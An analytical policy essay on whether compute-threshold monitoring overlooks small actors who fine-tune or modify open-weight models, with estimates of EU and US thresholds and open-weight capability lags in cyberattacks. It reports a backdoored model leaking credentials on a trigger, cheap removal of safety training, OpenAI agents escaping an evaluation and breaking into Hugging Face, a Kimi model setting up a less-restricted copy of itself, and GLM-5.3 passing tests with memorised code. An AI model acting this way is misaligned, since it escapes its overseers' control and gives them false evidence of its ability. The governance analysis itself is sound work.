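# Small actors and modified open-weight models as a gap in the detection of dangerous AI projects

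## The argument that watching only the largest projects leaves a gap

Frontier-scale monitoring is the search for dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) projects among the largest training runs, chip clusters and developers. Most proposals for detecting such projects take this approach, which suits what a government can observe. A regulator can hardly overlook a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts, but is much less certain to notice one person who downloads a finished AI model and retrains it on rented chips. Some researchers hold that a large part of the danger lies with small actors, meaning individuals, startups or criminal groups with far less computing power and revenue than the leading developers.

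According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba offers for download. They needed a public dataset and a rented GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip on which most AI models run). When the altered model ran inside a coding tool and the backdoor's trigger appeared, it handed over the project's credentials. Credential theft is far less serious than a catastrophe, but a search for large data centres would not have detected a project this small.

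### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output for a given input, and current systems have billions of them. Developers set the weights by training the model. They run examples through it, measure its errors and adjust the weights to reduce those errors. The first stage of training uses the most computation and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

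The usual unit for this work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step, and a model's training compute is the total number of such steps that went into it. A common rule of thumb reckons six operations for every weight and every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text would thus take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on more data, needs far less. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. If each example were 10,000 tokens long, training the same 100-billion-weight model on all of them once would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the original training. These are round numbers for illustration, and some fine-tuning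 uses much more, but they show why a measure that works well for original training can miss fine-tuning.

Running a trained model is called inference, and it takes compute. Many recent models use more compute for inference than their predecessors did because they work through intermediate steps before they answer. What a model can do therefore depends partly on how much compute its user has available when running it.

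An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change, while outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. The difference matters most for safeguards against harmful use. Some safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the weights. Others, such as input and output filters or bans on abusive accounts, sit outside the model and depend on whoever runs it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, banned and reported accounts after finding people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. A developer can't do this when its model runs on someone else's hardware.

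Refusals trained into a model's weights also offer limited protection, because further training can undo them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an older result in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model from 2023, for under $200 of computing. That model was far weaker than today's, and the result concerns its refusals rather than its capabilities. Still, the result gives a sense of how much less it costs to alter a model than to build one.

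Publication is also permanent. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already made.

Preemption, meaning action against an AI project before it has done harm, depends on detection. It ranges from inspections and legal orders to sabotage or force, and all of these require knowing where the project is or who runs it. Punishment can wait until investigators have traced a culprit, but by then the first harm, which might be enormous, has already happened. Open weights add another difficulty, because stopping one project leaves the same model in the hands of everyone else who downloaded it.

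### "Big Compute" and proliferation

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the best-known statement of the case for watching computing power. It lists narrow models that need little compute and have dangerous capabilities among the limits of this approach. It nonetheless recommends that governments leave small-scale computing alone, as one of several guardrails against harms such as the loss of personal privacy. The gap is therefore partly deliberate, and closing it would have drawbacks that the recommendation was meant to avoid.

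Edward Kembery developed the worry more fully in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), a Cambridge master's dissertation he submitted in July 2024 and posted publicly that December. He used the name "Big Compute" for the assumptions behind existing policy. Under these assumptions, capability comes from enormous quantities of computing, so few companies can afford to build powerful models and a regulator has few companies to watch. The size of a training run also gives advance warning of what the model may be able to do. And the chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so officials can count them and deny access to them.

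He contrasted this with a "Proliferation" paradigm, in which several technologies spread capability at once. Models get smaller for a given level of ability, people get more out of existing models through fine-tuning and clever prompting, and developers publish their weights. Networks of scattered machines might also replace a single data centre. Last on his list are hidden models, which he divided into those that fall below a reporting threshold, those that exceed it but go unreported, and those in another jurisdiction. He wrote that in each case, having the information to remove a threat before it materialises would seem an urgent priority.

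Kembery argued that proliferation leaves regulators with less visibility, many more places to enforce a rule, and mistakes that nobody can reverse. He suggested thinking of a high-water mark instead of a frontier, because older models below the mark remain available and somebody may later improve them. He was cautious about how far proliferation had gone. One decentralised network he examined offered 85 chips of a certain type, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400 of them. He also expected "Big Compute" governance to remain an important tool for large models, so he was arguing for adding to it.

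Other papers reach similar conclusions. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) objects that smaller models can match the largest ones in niche areas, some of them risky. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues from diminishing returns. If each further increase in training compute brings less improvement, the largest models' advantage shrinks, and actors with little capital end up with close to frontier capability. The paper doubts that restricting total compute would prevent this, referring to the thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute in the United States and 10²⁵ in the European Union, above which legal duties or monitoring apply.

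The most concrete recent version of this argument is *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), by a researcher at RAND, an American policy institute. Puri broke down historical cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes into the texts, images and recordings each campaign required, then estimated the computing power a model would need to produce them. A single older data-centre chip or a high-end desktop computer would have been enough for most of the campaigns. Ten of the older chips, available second-hand for thousands of dollars, exceeded his upper estimate for every campaign.

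Lowering the thresholds enough to block the harmful campaigns would also block a good deal of research and business. Puri measured several ordinary workloads, including protein structure prediction and the transcription of customer service calls, and found that each needed more computing than any of the campaigns. His estimates assume that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry out the campaigns, which he acknowledged nobody has fully proven.

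### The argument in five premises

Put together, these worries amount to an argument with five premises.

1. Dangerous capability comes within a small actor's reach.
2. Modification can make a released model more dangerous than it was at release.
3. Some small actors would make such modifications, by intent or through carelessness.
4. The resulting system could cause catastrophic harm even where others hold stronger AI.
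5. A regulator who relied on frontier-scale monitoring would not see the project.

The conclusion is that frontier-scale monitoring misses much of the risk.

How soon the first premise comes true depends on the capability lag, the time open-weight models take to match the abilities of closed ones. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year. Mozilla's September estimate, which appears in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, is just over four months.

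The argument depends on the premise about modification more than it may seem to. A large developer usually trained the model that a small actor downloads, probably in a data centre that a regulator could have watched, and if the finished model was already dangerous, somebody could have found out by testing it before release. There is a gap only if the model that officials tested differs from the one that people end up using. A contributor to Tech Policy Press described this worry in August 2026 and called it unpersuasive, because people can also strip the safeguards from closed models. That is a fair objection to treating open-weight models as uniquely unsafe, but it doesn't help the regulator much, because pre-release tests don't cover altered closed models either. A company that lets customers fine-tune its closed model on its own servers at least has some chance of noticing what they do.

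The third premise does not depend on malice. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change. A startup could therefore release a model less safe than the one it started with, believing it had only added a new skill.

The argument also needs all five premises to be true of the same project, so it isn't enough to show that one kind of project is easy and that another would be catastrophic. The campaigns in Puri's simulations are cheap, people already commit crimes like them, and nobody watching large clusters would notice them, but fraud and disinformation mostly fall short of catastrophe. A model that could guide a novice to a pandemic pathogen would satisfy the premise about harm, but it is doubtful whether a small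 actor can get one.

Even if the argument is sound, it might not show that monitoring misses "much" of the risk. One undetected project that satisfied all five premises would prove that a gap exists. Showing that the gap accounts for much of the risk requires comparing the danger from small actors with the danger from the large developers that regulators can watch, and the danger from large developers may be very large.

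### Misuse and loss of control

An AI project can be dangerous through misuse or through loss of control, and the strength of the argument depends on which is meant. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its operators did not intend, and they cannot stop it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the misuse of open-weight models under one heading and loss of control under another, alongside oversight of the AI development work that leading companies are increasingly automating.

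Biological attack is the clearest candidate on the misuse side. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major act of cyber, biological or chemical terrorism with AI assistance as a credible concern. In a post that Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he expects attackers to have the advantage in biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defending a population against it would take years in the best case. Amodei's company sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in the subject, although he opposed a ban on open-weight models in the same post. If he is right about the asymmetry, an attacker's model only has to be good enough for the task, and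 a government laboratory with a stronger model could not get people vaccinated in time. The argument may well succeed for biological attacks, provided that small actors can obtain such a model.

For loss of control, the most striking case so far suggests that the greater risk lies with the largest developers. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI is one of the best-resourced developers in the world, and frontier-scale monitoring covers such companies, though a regulator who only counted training compute would have missed what happened during a test. The programmer who writes as antirez generalised from the incident and argued that the first serious AI accident will very probably happen inside a frontier laboratory, while staff are testing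 a new model. On that view, the people with the most capable systems are also the most likely to lose control of one. A runaway system from a small actor would be weaker, and the defenders would have AI of their own. Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation after the guardrails on advanced closed models had blocked part of the work.

The security company Mindgard told CBS News that it had bypassed the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and that the model then set up an assistant for itself with even fewer restrictions. A Mindgard researcher thought such an agent could in theory create a swarm of others where its developer could not see them. No such agents escaped in this case, and a person had spent a week getting the model to that point. But if someone did this with bad intentions and then let the agents run, the misuse might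 lead to loss of control.

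## What frontier-scale monitoring sees and what falls below it

The last of the five premises is that a regulator relying on frontier-scale monitoring would not see a small actor's project. It is the easiest to test, because the legal thresholds are public and anyone can estimate how much computing a modification takes.

### What a regulator can observe

Training a leading model leaves traces long before the public can use it. The developer has to obtain chips, power, and the revenue or investors to pay for both. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thought that international oversight could therefore concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He noted that each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He also estimated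 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030, and that it would need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

Regulators can learn little from chips and power lines about what a model will be able to do, so they also depend on what developers tell them. Belfield sorted the reporting duties that governments had begun to impose into four groups: advance notice of a large training run, information about security, reports of large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. As one way to check such reports, he mentioned having an auditor send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

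Regulating models by their dangerous abilities would be more direct, but Belfield pointed out that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. Training compute is known earlier, because a company has to reserve the chips before it starts. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues give several more reasons for using compute in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. No developer can train a model without it, the amount is an objective number that others can verify afterwards, and more of it tends to produce a more capable model. They also count it as an advantage that a high threshold leaves small companies, universities and individual researchers alone.

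That last advantage creates the gap, because a measure that exempts small firms also misses criminals working at a small scale. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledged that training compute does not track every risk and that better algorithms could greatly reduce the amount an advanced model needs, so they wanted to use a threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny.

### The thresholds in law and in proposals

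The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, including amendments up to July 2026). Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's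 *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The European Commission can also designate a model regardless of its compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. This could in principle cover a small model, but one with a single dangerous skill might never qualify. The law defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. A small model with one dangerous skill might not even count as a general-purpose model, since the Commission's guidelines exclude systems that do only a narrow range of tasks, such as transcribing speech or modelling physical systems, however much compute went into them. A specialised biology model would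 probably be excluded for the same reason.

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Many developers don't publish that figure. If the modifier can't find or estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for models classed as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. Anyone who exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the full duties for such models.

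The European Commission acknowledged in the guidelines that few modifications might currently meet this test, and described the rule as mainly forward-looking. According to its *General FAQ*, the high threshold means that most fine-tuning will bring no provider duties, which the Commission presents as support for innovation. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they set out how the Commission intends to enforce the law.

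The duties in the European rules also fall only on whoever places a model on the market, so a criminal who fine-tuned a model and kept it for private use would probably not be a provider. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer must count the compute that generated any private training data, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. The new model can therefore gain some of the stronger model's ability while its official compute total stays low.

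American rules use a higher figure. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the main state laws on frontier AI, also use 10²⁶ and add a revenue test. In California, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A startup with less revenue is exempt from those duties even if it trains a very large model.

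An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have regulated fine-tuning directly. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the passed version covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million to fine-tune a model the bill already covered. These thresholds were evidently set with rival companies in mind.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have proposed the strictest limits, as part of an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligent AI. The agreement would prohibit anyone from using more than 10²⁴ FLOP for training or 10²³ FLOP for fine-tuning, whereas developers who exceed the European and American thresholds must give the authorities information and take precautions.

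### How far below the thresholds a modification falls

The earlier rule of thumb, six operations per weight per token, gives a sense of scale. Many recent models use only some of their weights, or parameters, for each token, so the calculation counts only these active parameters.

Suppose someone downloads a model with 50 billion active parameters and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, about 75 million English words.

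6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is about a hundred thousand times less than a third of 10²⁵. The other limits are also far away.

| Rule | Limit in FLOP | Limit as a multiple of the example |
|---|---|---|
| EU, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | about 330,000 |
| EU, modification of a systemic-risk model whose compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 110,000 |
| California and New York, frontier model | 10²⁶ | about 3.3 million |
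| SB 1047 (vetoed), fine-tuning | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1 million |
| MIRI proposal, training | 10²⁴ | about 33,000 |
| MIRI proposal, fine-tuning | 10²³ | about 3,300 |

Some kinds of further training use far more data than this example, but a project a thousand times as large would still be below every limit in the table. To reach the European fallback limit, the same person would have to fine-tune the model on about 11 trillion tokens, as much text as developers use to train some large models from scratch. The MIRI limit on fine-tuning would allow about 330 billion tokens.

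The physical signs are just as faint. In one of its examples, the European Commission assumes that an H100, a widely used data-centre chip, achieves half of its peak 989 trillion operations per second. At this rate, the fine-tuning would take about 17 hours on one chip. A model of this size normally needs several chips to hold it, so the job would more likely run on one rented eight-chip server for a little over two hours. Real projects run less efficiently and involve failed attempts, so they might take ten times as long. Such a server draws about ten kilowatts. A cloud company rents out many of them, mostly to customers with harmless purposes, and the size of this job would not make it stand out.

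Revenue, like power use, does not help a regulator detect the modification of an open-weight model. Developers' reports don't help either, because the modifier has no duty to file one. The modification itself therefore falls so far below what frontier-scale monitoring can detect that errors in the estimate hardly matter.

### Whether the thresholds could come down

An obvious response is to lower the thresholds. European law would allow this, because Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend them when technological change makes it necessary. But the pressure in Brussels has come from the concern that the current threshold will cover too many models. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described 10²⁵ as out of date because tens of models would soon exceed it. Experts and national governments had urged the Commission to revise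 the number, but it had not committed to doing so.

The number of models covered grows quickly as the compute threshold falls. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) found about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, and only two above 10²⁶. It forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a middle estimate of 165. The European Commission uses a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to decide whether a model is general-purpose. When the Commission's guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that level and another 126 possible cases, according to The Stack. The Commission's evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

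Kumar and Manning also looked at a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In their middle forecasts, it covers around 14 to 16 new models a year, a steady workload that would suit a small office. But as the largest runs grew, increasingly capable models would fall below the threshold.

None of these options would come close to covering the fine-tuning project in the example. A threshold would have to be 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP or lower to include it. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about seventy times higher. A threshold that low would apply to a great many student projects and company experiments.

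### Puri's comparison of harmful and ordinary computing

Puri's study, published in January 2026, quantifies the problem of lowering thresholds. Besides comparing harmful campaigns with ordinary uses of AI, he measured how quickly models of a given ability are shrinking. He downloaded test results for over 5,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face and averaged each model's scores on six tests, which cover mathematics, reasoning, specialist knowledge and following instructions. For each date, he took all the models that had already passed a given average score and recorded the size below which the smallest quarter fell. For an average score of 35%, this size dropped about tenfold in a year. That is a middling score, since the best model on the leaderboard had 52%. The size also fell substantially at the four other scores he examined, between 30% and 50%. Puri warned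 that developers may have tuned their models to the tests, in which case a high score would not mean that a model is useful. The trend still supports his argument about thresholds, because a smaller model generally takes less compute to train and run.

The simulated campaigns are based on four historical cases. In 2015, criminals defrauded the company Ubiquiti of more than $46 million by impersonating employees and requesting bank transfers. Around the Brexit referendum, a network of about 13,000 automated accounts posted some 65,000 messages. The other two cases are DeepNude, an application that produced fake nude images of real people, and telephone fraud with cloned voices. For the Ubiquiti case, Puri assumed about ten emails to each of a thousand employees over two weeks. The voice fraud had to work as a live conversation, so the system had to transcribe what the victim said, compose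 a reply and speak it, all within a second or two.

He measured how much computing each kind of output took on an NVIDIA V100, an older data-centre chip, and ran thousands of variations with different message lengths, image sizes and model sizes. He then raised the top of each resulting range tenfold to allow for work he had not modelled, such as researching a victim before writing to them, and cut the bottom to a tenth to allow for more efficient software. One V100 or one high-end desktop computer could still handle most of each widened range, and American export controls applied to neither.

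The compute needed for one campaign can be compared with the thresholds. A model uses about two operations per parameter to generate each token. Puri assumes 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, written by models with 2 to 30 billion parameters. On those assumptions, generating all the posts in the Brexit campaign would take between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The fine-tuning project in the earlier example takes at least fifty times more.

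Puri's own figures do not fully support his claim that all five ordinary workloads need more computing than any of the campaigns. He estimates 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP for eight hours of transcription in a call centre with 20 staff, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ for a day of screening emails for fraud in a company of a thousand people. Both are below the Brexit campaign. The email figure also seems to contain a mistake, since a thousand employees with a hundred emails of a hundred tokens each makes 10 million tokens, but Puri used 800,000. Correcting it would raise the estimate to about the bottom of the campaign's range. Four hours of object recognition in a self-driving car takes 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷, which overlaps with the campaign's range. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸, and only training a system to recommend advertisements, at 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹, clearly takes more than the campaign.

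It would be more accurate to say that harmful and ordinary uses overlap in how much computing they use. That overlap is enough to support Puri's practical conclusion. If a self-driving car uses as much computing in an afternoon as a disinformation campaign does in two weeks, no limit on computing can stop the campaign without also stopping the car.

The study has other limits. Nobody ran the campaigns, and the simulation leaves out much of what made the originals work. In the Ubiquiti case, Puri assumed that the attackers already had access to the company's email accounts, which may have been the hardest part. He also measured the compute needed to run models, while the legal thresholds in Europe and the United States count the compute needed to train them. The only link between the two measures is that all the models he considered fall below the European threshold for systemic risk. Puri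 also accepted that limits on compute still help against harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones.

### The visible training run behind the base model

The calculation so far leaves out the original model's training run, which may be the source of almost all the dangerous ability. If that run took 10²⁵ FLOP or more, a regulator could have known about it before it began. Belfield thought that no startup, academic group or open-source group could afford a training run at the frontier. On this view, it makes sense to look at large developers that are about to publish their weights.

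This is the best reason to doubt that premise 5 leaves a serious gap, and the European rules already partly reflect it. The Act exempts open-weight models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk, so the developer of a large open-weight model has the same duties to assess and reduce risks as the developer of a closed one. The one-third rule follows a similar logic. The European Commission justifies it by noting that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. A regulator could ask for evidence that the developer had tried to fine-tune its own model for harmful purposes before publishing it. One such test would cover thousands of later users with whom the regulator has no contact.

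This gives less protection when the dangerous model had no large, visible parent. Puri's measurements suggest that progressively smaller models can reach a given level of ability, and a distilled model may fall below the threshold even though a very large model helped to make it. The rules also came too late for some models. Providers that put a model on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and people have been downloading the open-weight ones in the meantime.

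A more basic difficulty is that a government can see a training run without having power over what happens next. Kumar and Manning note that neither the European Union nor the United States would apply its rules to models trained and offered only in another jurisdiction, such as China. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot publish some of the most widely used open-weight models. American officials might know from chip sales, power use or intelligence that such a company was training a new model, and they might estimate the model's size quite well. But they could not order the company to test the model or keep the weights private.

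European law reaches abroad to some extent. Under the Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public site for download in the Union counts as placing it on the market, wherever the developer is based. The Commission could then demand information, restrict access or impose a fine. This gives it some influence over companies that want European customers, but much less over those that don't. A developer can also avoid a provider's duties by clearly excluding the European market, though this would do little to stop a determined person in Europe from getting the files.

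To address the problem of jurisdiction, Belfield proposed an agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries could import advanced chips only if they had certified rules for frontier AI. Regulators within each country might eventually decide whether a developer could release a high-risk model. He expected such institutions to take years or decades to build. Withholding chips would also mainly affect future training runs, since a company needs hardly any computing power to publish a model it has already trained.

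## How soon dangerous capability comes within a small actor's reach

The first premise holds only if dangerous capability comes within a small actor's reach. The easiest way to get it is to download a model that a large developer has already paid to train. A small actor could also run a smaller model on cheap hardware, or train one from scratch if that became affordable.

### Cyberattacks with downloaded models

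The most careful measurement of the capability lag is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The study compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

The first test consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled software does. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical job and little knowledge of security, while the hardest eight normally require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model five months older.

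The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. To take it over, an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading cyber models. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months based on both tests. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

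The runs were cheap. At advertised prices, a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12.

AISI thought it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. But the test was also easier than a real attack, since the network had no defenders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. When a model got stuck, the testers could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. They also warned that the results might not hold in the future. Two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in April 2026, and nobody knew whether open-weight models would repeat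 those advances as quickly.

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, shortly before its developer, Moonshot, was due to publish the weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

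The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models turned an average of 20 of the 41 flaws into the most serious kind of attack, which lets the intruder run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

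UK AISI and CAISI described these results as preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to see the most the models could do. Ordinary customers can't do that, so a criminal who chose Kimi K3 over a closed model would give up less capability than the scores suggest.

Z.ai then trained its next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find security flaws. When the company announced the model in August 2026, it considered GLM-5.3 capable enough to justify holding back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, only two American models did better on ExploitBench.

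Outsiders disagree about how close GLM-5.3 came to the frontier. The security company Irregular gave it 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, and it completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model (Help Net Security, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compares it to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier, and describes both models as strong at building complete attacks without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason for some caution about the comparison.

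The research organisation Epoch AI combines many cyber tests into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported that, on this index, GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If that gap is measured back from August, GLM-5.3 matches models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's comparison would then somewhat overstate GLM-5.3's capability.

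Even so, GLM-5.3 can do serious damage. In a controlled test, Epoch AI gave it security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model used them to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), which most criminal groups could afford.

### General ability and the spread of estimates

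Measurements of general ability usually give a shorter lag. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months. In May 2026, it found an average of four months since the start of the year. Both figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), a blog post of 3 December 2026, has the newest figures. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model overall, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it in November. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, so this measure doesn't show a steady trend in either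 direction.

| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 internal tests | Cyberattacks | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 6 months (Ergo) |

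Part of the spread comes from when the lag is measured. A lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model comes out and grows daily until a better one appears. By the time of Raschka's post, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, up from 64. The lag also depends on which date is used for the closed model, because developers may have had a model for months before selling it, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders.

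The scores are also uncertain. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, with a plausible range of about 148 to 159. The bottom of that range is just above the score of OpenAI's o3, a closed model from a year earlier, and the top is about level with GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. The errors for different models are probably correlated, which makes the comparison more reliable than this range suggests, but a one-month difference between two estimates means very little.

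The longer lag in cyber ability may result from filters on closed models. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of one of Anthropic's Claude models. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so Claude's answers would provide plenty of training data on ordinary programming but very little on hacking. This would explain why Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure but did poorly on ExploitBench. If so, filters on closed models slow the spread of the most dangerous skills even to people who never use those models. Developers can still get around this by training on cyber tasks directly, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

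There is also a good case that public benchmarks understate the lag. A developer can train on the published questions, by accident or to improve its score. Open-weight models tend to look further behind on tests whose questions are secret. Developers of closed models have the same temptation, but they have many more paying customers who complain when a model with good scores does poor work.

Familiar material can distort a model's test results. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security, in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, the model had used code it remembered from training, which meant it could compare the altered code with the original instead of finding the flaw by analysis. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so the effect makes scores less reliable in general and doesn't by itself show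 that open-weight models are further behind.

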